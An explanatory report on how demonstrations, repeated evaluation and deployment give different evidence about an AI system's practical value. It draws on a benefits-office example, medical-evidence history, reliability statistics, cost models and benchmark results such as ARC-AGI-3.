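# From demonstration to repeated evaluation to deployment: testing whether an AI capability has reliable practical value

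## Three questions to ask of an AI capability

People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) can ask three questions to judge whether a system has reliable practical value. Each needs its own evidence, because a yes to one does not settle the next. The first is whether the system can do the task at all, which a single demonstration can show. The second is how reliably it does the task, and for whom, which requires repeated evaluation. The third is whether an organisation can keep the system working, which requires evidence from deployment in its ordinary work.

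### Letters to a benefits office

An imaginary city office pays housing support and receives 400 letters a week. In one letter, a claimant says that her employer cut her hours in March and asks whether her payment will change. A clerk needs about half an hour to find her file, check the rule on changed income, work out the new amount and write a reply she can understand. A software company offers the office an AI agent to do this instead.

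An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. This one opens the file, searches the rulebook, runs the calculation and writes the reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that agents work "with little to no human oversight", which is much of their appeal to an office short of clerks. The model runs within a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The office would buy the model and scaffold together, and a result the company got with one scaffold may not hold with another.

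At the sales meeting the company puts the woman's letter on a screen, and three minutes later the agent has produced a correct and courteous answer. This is a demonstration, meaning one success, or a selected few, under conditions chosen by the presenter. The office manager may have doubted that any software could put together a case file, a rulebook and a muddled letter, but she has now seen it done. She can claim that this version of the agent has succeeded at least once with this letter and this file. She does not know how many letters the company tried before choosing this one, or whether the agent would give the same answer again that afternoon. Generative models produce their output partly at random, a property that *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) calls model stochasticity.

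A single success is enough for some purposes. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting AI systems a small number of long, messy, real tasks and studying closely what happens, as early warning of capabilities that may soon become widespread. The manager could likewise use the demonstration at the sales meeting to start thinking about what her clerks will do in two years' time, but not to decide who answers Monday's post.

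For that, she needs repeated evaluation, which means running many trials under stated conditions and counting the failures. Her staff might draw 1,000 old letters at random, run the agent on each several times, and have experienced clerks mark the replies without knowing whether a colleague or the agent wrote them. If the office then uses the same letters and marking scheme to score other companies' agents, it has built a benchmark, a standardised test that compares systems on the same tasks.

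Suppose the agent handles 400 letters a week and gets 95% of them right, leaving 20 wrong answers. Suppose also that 40 of the letters come from people writing in a second language, and that 15 of the 20 wrong answers go to them. Those claimants get a wrong answer 37.5% of the time, and everyone else 1.4% of the time. The question should therefore include "for whom", because the 95% figure, though accurate for the office as a whole, is badly misleading about the people most likely to need help.

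Marks on the agent's replies still do not show what using it changes. A correct letter may take a clerk so long to verify that the office saves nothing, a problem that Schwartz and Waters say accuracy scores can hide. A randomised trial measures the change directly by assigning people or tasks at random to use the system or not. Here the office would randomly assign each incoming letter to the agent or to a clerk. Two months later, it would compare how many claimants in each group received the right payment, how long they waited, how many appealed, and how many staff hours each group required. Because the assignment was random, the office can attribute any difference larger than chance would produce to the agent.

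Buyers of AI systems do not always keep the right to test them. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school, with its own experts on AI governance, whose licence for a new AI platform would have forbidden any "test or review" of it. The restriction was removed in last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues think that organisations adopting AI often leave basic questions unanswered: whether a system works as intended, for whom, and at what cost and with what side effects. These questions are close to the three in this section.

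Deployment is the third stage. Bengio and colleagues use the word for putting a system into operational use. Here it must also cover routine use by an organisation that bears the costs, deals with the errors and maintains the system. In April the city changes its rule on irregular income, and in June the company replaces the model inside the agent. Somebody has to correct the rulebook, run the old letters again, handle the appeals and find the money for all of it. After months of good drafts, the clerks who check the agent's work may stop reading carefully, a tendency known as automation bias. At this stage the office wants to be able to claim that the benefit lasts, at a cost it accepts.

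A year of continued use does not establish this, since an office can keep paying for a tool that nobody has checked. The office needs records, and it has to plan them early. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which takes automated driving as its main example, warns that some questions cannot be answered after deployment if nobody designed the measurements with them in mind. If the benefits office stores only the letters it sends and discards the drafts, it can never work out how often a clerk had to correct one. The same paper proposes a test that suits all three stages, which is to ask what claim a measurement supports, under which conditions and with what assumptions.

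### Capability, reliability and practical value

In this report, capability means what a system can do at least sometimes. Reliability is how consistently the system does what it is meant to do over repeated use under stated conditions. Practical value is how much better off people are with the system than they would otherwise have been, after subtracting what it costs them.

Some disagreements over whether an AI system "can" do a job are about what the word means. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them in specific conditions. Schwartz and Waters restrict the term to what a model can "reliably perform", so by their definition the sales meeting did not establish a capability. The looser definition is more convenient here because it lets us measure reliability separately.

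Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. For the office, failure has to include more than wrong sums. A letter that gives the right amount but discloses a neighbour's income is a failure, and so, on their account, is a right answer that the agent reached by inventing a rule. But an agent that finds the file incomplete and passes the letter to a clerk has succeeded, even though it did not answer the letter. The description of the operating conditions would specify the kinds of letter, the languages and the version of the rulebook. The evidence holds only as long as those conditions do, so the April rule change and the June model swap each require new tests on whatever they affect.

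Pan and colleagues also hold that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability. This seems slightly too strict. Testing a system on 1,000 letters and counting the failures gives some evidence of how dependable it is on similar letters. But the test doesn't show how dependable the system will be next year, and an average counts a misspelt name and a stopped rent payment as equally serious mistakes.

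They also warn that failures can arise where the parts of a system connect. An agent may retrieve a rule that the city has since replaced and present it as current, and a busy clerk may then sign the letter. Testing the model alone would miss this failure, in which the claimant gets a wrong answer even though the search worked, the prose was clear, and the clerk followed the procedure.

An agent's practical value depends on more than its reliability. An agent that acknowledges every letter is useless to an office whose email system already does so, while a much less reliable agent that drafts letters might be very useful. Suppose one draft in five is wrong, and a clerk checks each draft in five minutes, catches every error, and rewrites the bad drafts from scratch in 30 minutes. The average letter then takes her 5 + (0.2 × 30) = 11 minutes, compared with 30 without the agent. If checking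 takes 25 minutes because she has to go back through the whole file, the average rises to 31 minutes and the office would do better without the agent. The agent's error rate is the same in both cases, but the errors are harder to find in the second, and how easily a person can find them depends on the work as much as on the software.

Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* explains why AI has to rely on this kind of counting. In the older sciences, he writes, reliable technology rests on principled understanding, such as the physics used to predict a rocket's path. Modern AI has advanced mostly through large-scale experiments and benchmark performance, with limited understanding of how or why its systems work. An engineer can't deduce from reading through a model that it will mishandle letters from people with two part-time jobs, so someone has to test it on such letters.

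### The medical ancestry of the argument

The form of the three-stage argument comes from medicine and predates the versions used in AI. Schwartz and Waters describe three layers of evidence: what a model can do in principle, what happens in one particular setting, and what happens across many settings over time. They put benchmarks in the first layer, whereas this report counts them as repeated evaluation.

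In *Effectiveness and efficiency*, a short book that became very influential, the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane (1972) argued that doctors should justify what they did with evidence from randomised trials. *The need for a rationalist turn in evidence‐based medicine* lists the questions he asked them, including how anyone knew that a treatment worked, whether it worked better than the alternative, what it cost, and why doctors kept using it if it was not worth the cost.

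In *Can it work?*, published in the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, the later clinical epidemiologist Brian Haynes (1999) posed three questions about a treatment and matched each to a term. Efficacy ("Can it work?") is the extent to which a treatment does more good than harm under ideal circumstances. Effectiveness ("Does it work in practice?") is the extent to which it does so under the usual circumstances of care. Efficiency ("Is it worth it?") relates the effect to the resources it consumes. Haynes credits all three concepts to Cochrane. According to Berg (2021), in *Why Only Efficiency, and Not Efficacy, Matters in Psychotherapy Practice*, Cochrane wrote "effectiveness" where others said "efficacy" because he disliked the second word, so "effectiveness" in his 1972 book means what Haynes calls efficacy.

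An efficacy trial tests a treatment under conditions that favor it. In the usual trial, as Haynes describes it, the patients are carefully diagnosed, have no other serious illness, and are likely to take the medicine as told. The doctors follow a strict protocol and have extra staff. The trial compares the treatment with a placebo, although an ordinary doctor would want to know how it compares with the best existing treatment. Haynes defends putting every treatment through such a trial first, because most fail at this stage and those that do will surely fail in ordinary conditions. *Tempering implementation optimism* attributes a similar view to Flay, who held that researchers must demonstrate efficacy before a test of effectiveness can mean much.

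Success in testing carries over to ordinary use less well than failure does. Ordinary doctors misdiagnose patients or prescribe the treatment wrongly. Haynes writes that patients typically take less than half of what they are prescribed, and many communities cannot get the newest treatments at all. He borrows Muir Gray's example that what works at Sloan Kettering, a high-technology cancer centre, may not work very well in Kettering, a small British community. The equivalent problems in the benefits office are a clerk who skips the check, a claimant who photographs only half the letter, and a branch with an old scanner.

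The parallel with medicine has limits, mainly because an AI demonstration is weaker evidence than an efficacy trial. An efficacy trial is a repeated evaluation, with a comparison group and a count of the patients who did not improve. A single successful run has neither, so it is closer to a doctor's report of one patient who recovered. Haynes also uses the efficacy stage to rule treatments out, but a failed demonstration does not rule out an AI capability. If the agent gets the letter wrong at the sales meeting, a better scaffold might fix it within a week. A drug stays the same substance after approval, whereas the company can replace the model inside the agent in June. Haynes's third question is about price, and with an AI system, one must also ask whether last year's answer still holds.

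Berg also objects to the whole sequence, on behalf of psychotherapists. He argues that efficacy measures quality for research, not for practice. A therapist faces one patient, and knowledge about a treatment is useful only if this therapist can help this patient with it. By the same reasoning, the manager of the benefits office could go straight to live use, where the value lies. But in live use the claimants bear the errors. Twenty wrong letters a week may include one that stops somebody's rent money, while a test on last year's letters takes her clerks some afternoons and affects nobody's payments.

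## Why success at one stage does not guarantee the next

The agent at the sales meeting answered one letter correctly. An agent that answers such letters correctly in only 5% of fresh attempts could still have passed that demonstration, so the manager cannot confidently rule out a success rate that low. She needs repeated trials to estimate the rate. To judge whether it is high enough, she also needs to know how much harm errors do, how many of them her clerks catch, and how her office differs from the places that have already tried the agent.

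### At least once, or every time

Researchers who run an agent several times on the same task can report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent, both follow from p. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The chance of at least one success in k attempts and the chance that all k succeed both equal p for a single attempt, and the gap between them widens as k grows. An agent with p = 0.3 fails most of the time, yet eight attempts at a letter give at least one correct answer 94% of the time. An agent with p = 0.9 gets all eight right only 43% of the time. A buyer who compares the 94% with the 43% could easily choose the less reliable agent.

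Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents whose users expect consistent behaviour. One success is enough only if someone can easily identify it. A programmer can run eight versions of a function through automatic tests and keep the one that passes. The benefits office has no such test for a letter, so a clerk has to read the drafts. Suppose the agent with p = 0.3 writes eight drafts and she reads them in turn, stopping at the first correct one. She reads 3.1 drafts on average. If each draft takes five minutes to check, she spends an average of about 17 minutes per letter, including the few she has to write herself, compared with 30 minutes without the agent. If each draft takes 25 minutes to check, the average rises to about 80 minutes.

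Testers estimate p from C successes in N runs. Using C/N as p in the formulas gives estimates that are on average too low for pass@k and too high for pass^k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an unbiased estimator for pass@k, which is the share of all possible sets of k runs from the N that contain at least one success. Ten runs with three successes contain 45 pairs, of which 24 include a success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 53%, compared with 51% from the plain formula. Three of the pairs consist of two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is about 7%, compared with 9% from the plain formula.

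The same paper interprets the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a sign that a system can produce solutions but does not do so consistently. Developers may take a wide gap as a reason to train the model further, so that it produces good answers more often. But pass@k describes repeated attempts by the present system, and the paper points out that it neither predicts nor limits what the system will achieve after training. A high pass@k therefore does not show that an agent only needs tuning to become reliable. Current agents can be very inconsistent. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the model Kimi-K3 solved 94% of simulated business tasks at least once in twenty attempts, but solved only 18% all twenty times.

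### What an average leaves out

So far p has referred to one kind of letter, but a benchmark usually reports an average over many tasks. Two agents with the same average can behave very differently.

Suppose two agents each average 50%. The first has an even chance of success on every attempt, so its pass^4, the chance of succeeding on all four attempts at a letter, is 0.5^4, or about 6%. The second always succeeds on half the letters and always fails on the rest, so its pass^4 is 50%. Their pass@4 scores, which measure the chance of at least one success in four attempts, are 94% and 50% respectively. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails randomly at the same rate.

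The office would have to manage these agents differently. If one agent's failures are all on letters about irregular income, the manager can send those letters to clerks and let the agent answer the rest. Running that agent again on a failed letter would waste money. If the other agent fails at random, a second run often helps, but every kind of letter needs checking.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general result that if the success probability p varies from task to task, the true pass^k is the average of p^k over the tasks, which is at least as large as the k-th power of the average p. Raising the 50% average to the fourth power gives 6% for both agents, which is too low by a factor of eight for one of them. The paper recommends investigating any large difference between the calculated and observed figures before treating repeated runs as independent trials. Such a difference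 can come from tasks of unequal difficulty, or from a prompt template or stored results that the runs share.

Real agents can fall between these two extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation METR, describes an agent running GPT-5, a model from 2025. Its 50% time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, meaning METR predicts that it would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has a 50% chance of success, the average success rate is 50% and pass^4 is about 35%.

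### How many clean trials a low failure rate needs

All these figures also carry sampling error, and *Don't Pass@k* (2025) says the usual metrics often don't account for it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, notes that the difference between 60% and 70% success over 20 trials may be noise. The problem is worst for rare failures, because a test of ordinary size may contain none of them.

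Suppose the office most fears a letter that wrongly stops somebody's rent payment, and finds no such letter among n test letters. Let f be the true rate of this failure. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean test is (1 − f)^n. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this result the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The rule gives an upper limit at 95% confidence, meaning that if the true failure rate were any higher, fewer than one test in twenty would show no failures.

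Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule of three when keyhole operations were spreading and some surgeons were claiming series with no deaths or no complications. They recommended the approximation for more than 30 patients. The exact formula is better for smaller numbers. After 20 trials without a failure, it gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 13.9%, where the rule gives 15%. After 50, it gives 5.8%. A robot that succeeds 20 times in a row could therefore still have a failure rate of one in eight.

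Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. The benefits office receives 400 letters a week, so 3,000 letters would take more than seven weeks to arrive. If one failure turns up during the test, the office needs about 4,700 trials to make the same claim. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, about 20 people would have their rent money stopped each year. Proving a self-driving car safe takes so many road miles for the same reason. METR says it does not publish time horizons at 99% success because they would require many more tasks, and because a few broken tasks would distort the result much more at that level.

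A clean test can still be good evidence against common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful output from a model. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. A model that produces harmful output on 1% of such prompts would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time. A model that does so on 1 in 1,000 would pass 59% of the time, so a clean result does little to rule out that rate. Kaur wants laboratories to publish the upper limit, which is 0.57% for 520 clean prompts, instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful output.

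The 3,000 trials also have to be independent, and often they are not. Benchmark writers tend to produce many variants of a few templates, and a model that handles one variant will probably handle the next. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. Kaur's example has 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, which gives a divisor of 3.4, so 3,000 test letters provide about as much information as 880 independent ones. *Physical AI* describes a similar problem with robot trials that share an operator or a physical setup.

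Testers also have to say what they are counting. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on an older model, Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts drew at least one response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those responses were judged more harmful. Readers can use the published figures to estimate how many prompts are risky, but they can't work out the failure rate per response, which matters because responses are what users receive.

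### From reliability to value

Suppose a company knows from careful testing how accurately its agent settles warranty claims. Each correctly settled claim saves the company $10 in staff time, and each undetected error loses it $150. An employee can review the agent's decisions for $3 a claim and catch 80% of the errors. A caught error saves nothing, because someone then has to settle the claim by hand.

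Let a be the agent's accuracy. Without review, the average claim is worth

10a − 150(1 − a) = 160a − 150 dollars,

which is zero at a = 93.75%. With review, only a fifth of the errors get through, so the average claim is worth

10a − 0.2 × 150(1 − a) − 3 = 40a − 33 dollars,

which is zero at 82.5%. Review makes a weaker agent usable. It also has a limit, because it saves $120 for each error the agent makes and costs $3 whether the agent makes one or not. Once errors fall below 2.5% of claims, at an accuracy of 97.5%, review costs more than it saves.

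The company also has to pay for upkeep, as the benefits office does when its rules or its model change. If upkeep costs $4,000 a month and the company handles 1,000 claims a month, upkeep adds $4 to the cost of each claim.

| Accuracy | Without review | With review | Better option after upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −$22,000 | −$1,000 | −$5,000 |
| 90% | −$6,000 | $3,000 | −$1,000 |
| 95% | $2,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
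| 97.5% | $6,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| 99% | $8,400 | $6,600 | $4,400 |

At 90% accuracy, the agent loses $6,000 a month on its own and makes $3,000 a month with a reviewer, but $4,000 in monthly upkeep turns that gain into a $1,000 loss. The company could make a profit without a better model if it handled more than 1,333 claims a month at the same accuracy and upkeep cost. A firm with fewer claims would lose money even with the same software, staff and test results.

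The reviewer's 80% catch rate matters as much as the agent's accuracy. If the reviewer grows used to good decisions and catches only half the errors, the $3,000 gain at 90% accuracy becomes a $1,500 loss before upkeep, even though the agent has not changed. If a supplier offers a second AI agent as the reviewer, the company should measure its catch rate on the first agent's mistakes, because two agents running the same model may be wrong about the same claims. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of separate components without evidence that they fail independently.

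*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) proposes putting dollar prices on errors, delays and cases where a model declines to answer, so that an organisation can compare systems on a single scale. As an illustration, it estimates the price of a wrong medical diagnosis by multiplying a malpractice payout of $500,000 by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, which it puts at about 1 in 1,500 based on published rates of claims and errors. The result is $333, although the paper also gives the figure as about $1,000. Both figures cover only the cost to the doctor or the insurer. They leave out what the error costs a patient who never sues, so a hospital that used either figure to choose an AI system would be ignoring most of the harm.

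A company can also underestimate the average cost of an error if a few errors are very expensive. Suppose 99 errors in 100 cost the company $10 and one costs $14,010, for an average of $150. A test on 1,000 claims at 90% accuracy produces about 100 errors, and there is a 37% chance that none of them will be the expensive kind. In that case, the company would estimate that each error costs $10 and expect unreviewed use to earn $8,000 a month, but in the long run it would lose an average of $6,000 a month.

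Zellinger and Thomson conclude that organisations automating meaningful work should typically buy the most powerful model available, since errors probably cost far more than running the model. This is good advice for the warranty company when it chooses a model, because a few cents a claim matter little beside $150 for a mistake. But the same reasoning would mislead the company about its whole budget, because it leaves out review and upkeep. With review at 90% accuracy, undetected errors cost $3,000 a month, less than the combined cost of the reviewer at $3,000 and upkeep at $4,000.

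### From one place to another

These calculations depend on future cases resembling the test cases. Kaur shows that a test with no failures does not limit the failure rate in use unless something links the two sets of cases, since all the failures may occur in a kind of case that is rare in the test and common in practice. Randomised trials have the same problem, which the philosopher Nancy Cartwright has worked on for many years.

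Cartwright (2011), in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, accepts that an ideal randomised controlled trial (RCT) can prove that a treatment caused the outcome in some of the people studied. She calls this an "it works somewhere" claim. Someone choosing a treatment or a policy needs a different claim, "it will work for us", which the trial does not establish.

Her lecture Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, sets out the reasoning with a simple equation:

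Y = a + bX + W

Here Y is the outcome for one person, X is the policy, a is that person's starting level, and W is the contribution of other causes. The term b is how much the policy contributes for that person, and a trial estimates the average of b over the people in it. Cartwright argues that b stands for all the supporting factors the policy needs to work, which vary between people and places. The average will be the same elsewhere only if the same combinations of factors are equally common there, or by luck.

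An agent might save a clerk 12 minutes on a letter when the claimant's file is complete and add six minutes when it is not. A trial in an office where 90% of files are complete would find an average saving of 10.2 minutes a letter. In an office where 30% are complete, the same agent would add an average of 0.6 minutes a letter. The second office would therefore be wrong to rely on the trial's average, even though the trial measured it correctly.

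Cartwright's main example is a nutrition project in rural areas of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, home to about nine million people, which taught mothers about feeding their children and supplied extra food. Malnutrition there fell significantly, and World Bank evaluators credited this and other nutrition programmes with half to three quarters of the fall. Bangladesh copied the project. After six years, Save the Children UK found malnutrition as common in the project areas as outside them, although caregivers in the project areas generally knew more about looking after children than those elsewhere.

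Families in Bangladesh often fed a child the project's food instead of the usual meal, and gave that meal to someone else. The project had trained mothers, but they often did not decide what their children ate. Men did the shopping in rural areas, and in many joint households the mother-in-law ran the women's domain.

Cartwright derives four requirements from cases like this for carrying a result to a new place. The same causal principle must hold in both places, and the supporting factors must be present. What the policy provides must also play the same role in both places. Food from the project was extra food in Tamil Nadu, but in Bangladesh it often replaced a meal. Finally, every step from policy to outcome must work. The process can fail at a late step, as when fathers pressured to attend parenting classes learn something but also feel humiliated, and some become more aggressive at home.

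The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, whom Cartwright quotes, think this asks too much, because they expect differences between settings to be limited enough for the past to be informative about the future. They point to Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid mothers who attended clinics and sent their children to school, and to the thirty countries that adopted similar schemes. Cartwright responds by citing Progresa's founder, Santiago Levy, who said that such a scheme would obviously fail in many places that want one, in some because they lack the clinics.

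GRADE, an influential system for grading medical evidence, also starts from the assumption that results carry over. It advises users not to mark evidence down for differences between populations unless they have a compelling reason to think the biology differs enough to change the effect substantially. Cartwright and Marcellesi, in *EBP*, object that GRADE gives no justification for this default and ignores differences in behaviour and surroundings. Their minimum conditions are that the treatment is also a cause of the outcome in the new population, and that this population contains at least one group whom it helps. These conditions allow the treatment to harm everyone else, so an organisation counting its costs also needs to know the average effect.

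The Bangladesh case shows that even success across 20,000 villages can be a poor guide to whether a programme will work in the next country. It is a single case that Cartwright chose because it failed, so it cannot show how often copied programmes fail.

Extrapolation is easiest to justify when people understand why something works and the reason holds widely. Cartwright's examples are magnets and the Heimlich manoeuvre, the abdominal thrusts that clear a blocked airway. The manoeuvre relies on a bodily structure that almost everyone shares, so it does not need a new trial in each place. Local conditions still have to be right, since a magnet will not lift wood or iron that is too heavy for it. *When randomization is not enough* uses the same idea to explain why trials of beta-blockers, a class of heart drug, have had conflicting results: the drugs' effects on the body are stable, but the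 benefit to patients depends on the setting.

A result also carries over if the people studied are a representative sample of the people the organisation will serve. Cartwright considers such samples rare, but they are less rare in AI testing. If the benefits office draws 1,000 of its own recent letters at random, it has a representative sample of them, and the remaining risk is that next year's letters will differ.

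*Transporting the effect of the ASSIST school‐based smoking prevention intervention* describes another option, statistical methods that estimate what a trial would have found in a different population without repeating it. In the example of the complete and incomplete files, the second office could weight the trial's separate results for each kind of file, 12 minutes saved and six lost, by its own mix. It would correctly predict a loss of 0.6 minutes a letter. One study reviewed in *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?* adjusted the results of two heart-failure trials to fit the more complex patients in a Scottish registry.

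These methods make Cartwright's pessimism less warranted, but they still require local knowledge. The second office can reweight the results only if the trial recorded which files were complete and the office knows what proportion of its own files are complete. If the office also has handwritten files and the trial included none, the trial provides no results for those files that the office could reweight.

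A supplier can copy software exactly, which is an advantage over a nutrition project. The same version of a model, with the same scaffold and settings, should respond to the same letter about as well in one office as in another. But the files, clerks and claimants differ between offices, and most of the supporting factors depend on them.

Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025), in *Does this policy work here?*, turn the argument into a method. Planners write down each step by which a policy is supposed to produce its result. For each step, they list what must be in place, what could stop or weaken it, and what could guard against that. One example is a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados. The cost of a higher price can deter shoppers, but only if they notice it and mind it more than they want the drink. The higher price can also remind them of the government's health warnings, if they connect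 the increase with the tax and care about their health. Some manufacturers found cheaper ways to make their drinks, so they did not have to raise prices as much.

One step at the benefits office is turning the agent's draft into a correct letter. This requires a complete file, a current rulebook and a clerk with time to check, and a backlog in the post room could prevent it. Much of this can be learned before any trial begins. In Bangladesh, according to the evaluator Howard White, reading the anthropological literature revealed the influence of mothers-in-law.

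## What a single demonstration shows

How much the correct letter at the sales meeting reveals about the agent's success rate depends on what the company did beforehand.

Suppose the manager thinks the agent is either good, answering 90% of such letters correctly, or poor, answering 5% correctly. If the company ran the agent once in front of her, and would have let her see a failure, a good agent is 18 times as likely as a poor one to produce a correct answer. Suppose instead that the company practised in private, making up to 60 attempts and saving the first correct answer to show her. A poor agent would produce at least one correct answer 95% of the time, and a good agent almost always would. A good agent is then only 1.05 times as likely as a poor one to produce the answer she sees, so she learns almost nothing about which one she is buying. She could recover most of the lost information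 by choosing a letter from that morning's post and asking the company to run the agent on it once.

### What the audience does not see

Demonstrations usually leave out how many attempts failed, how much people helped, how the presenter chose the inputs, and what the run cost.

Launch videos rarely come with a count of failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, includes clips of the model hunting for an apartment, looking for a pediatrician and dealing with an appointment at the DMV, the American vehicle licensing office. A footnote gives the elapsed time of the runs and describes the clips as "edited excerpts". Viewers can learn how long one successful search took, but not how many searches failed. The same page is more informative about SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of those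 tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, so readers can see how much the retries added.

Companies also choose who sees a model first. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the industry, called Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but complained that enthusiasts got an early look at the model and sceptics did not. This matters because early testers supply most of the examples that circulate in the first week.

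People can help an AI system during a run, by restarting it or giving it a hint, or beforehand, by building a scaffold suited to the task. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) documents the second kind of help in unusual detail. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of a competition based on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games with no stated rules. It uses a freely available model, which he compressed to fit the permitted hardware. He also had the system's agents save confirmed rules, discarded guesses and reusable scripts to files, and one of his entries switched to a further-trained version of the model after six hours. He attributes the result to many such choices together, but someone who watched only a recording of the games would probably credit the model alone.

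The choice of inputs can matter just as much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) opens with a video of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, clearing all six levels of one game. Across all the public games, the model scored 38.3% on a scale that compares its efficiency with human players'. OpenAI published both results, but anyone who saw only the video would have expected much better performance.

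A model can also do well on inputs because it has seen them before. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on it. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The recent flaws may be harder to exploit, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop. Either way, the 39.0% score is more relevant to a buyer who has new software to test.

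Cost is the easiest of the four to report. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists a dollar cost beside every score. Astra's best run under standard conditions cost $26,098. For comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished.

### The same model under two setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a repeated evaluation because each model plays many games, but it shows how much a result can depend on conditions that the audience of a demonstration never sees. The player must explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and then win in few moves. ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles.

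In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it did so with an adapted setup and scored 70.3% on the standard one. Other leading models show similar gaps. The table combines Faisal's figures with those from ARC Prize and its summary page, *Results*, which gives one score per model.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
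|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Even the models' ranking depends on the setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points under standard conditions but loses by two under adapted ones.

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and, when the conversation grows too long, summarizes the older part, a step called compaction. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both setups at six levels of reasoning effort. Standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and adapted scores from 96.7% to 99.9%. The best adapted run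 also cost about $7,000 less than the best standard one.

OpenAI had argued for the adapted setup since July. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that earlier in the year, ARC Prize had studied 160 recorded games by two older models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found three recurring reasoning errors that it thought explained why both scored below 1%. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's games, it attributed much of the trouble to the test software. The software discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again, and it also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and switching on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to work with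 these settings and uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so a test without them measures something customers never use.

François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out software custom-made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can switch on. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered it tolerable if they report the settings and the cost. By September, ARC Prize was running the adapted setup itself, so its tests of GPT-6 Astra amount to an outside repeat of OpenAI's demonstration, with a newer model and games not in the public set. The adapted setup still added at least 35 points at every level of effort.

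OpenAI is right about customers who will use the model with those settings, because the adapted score is closer to what they will get. The standard score is more useful for comparing models under equal conditions or measuring how well a model performs with minimal support. ARC Prize now reports both scores. It still thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system able to learn any skill a human can as efficiently as a human, should succeed under the standard setup.

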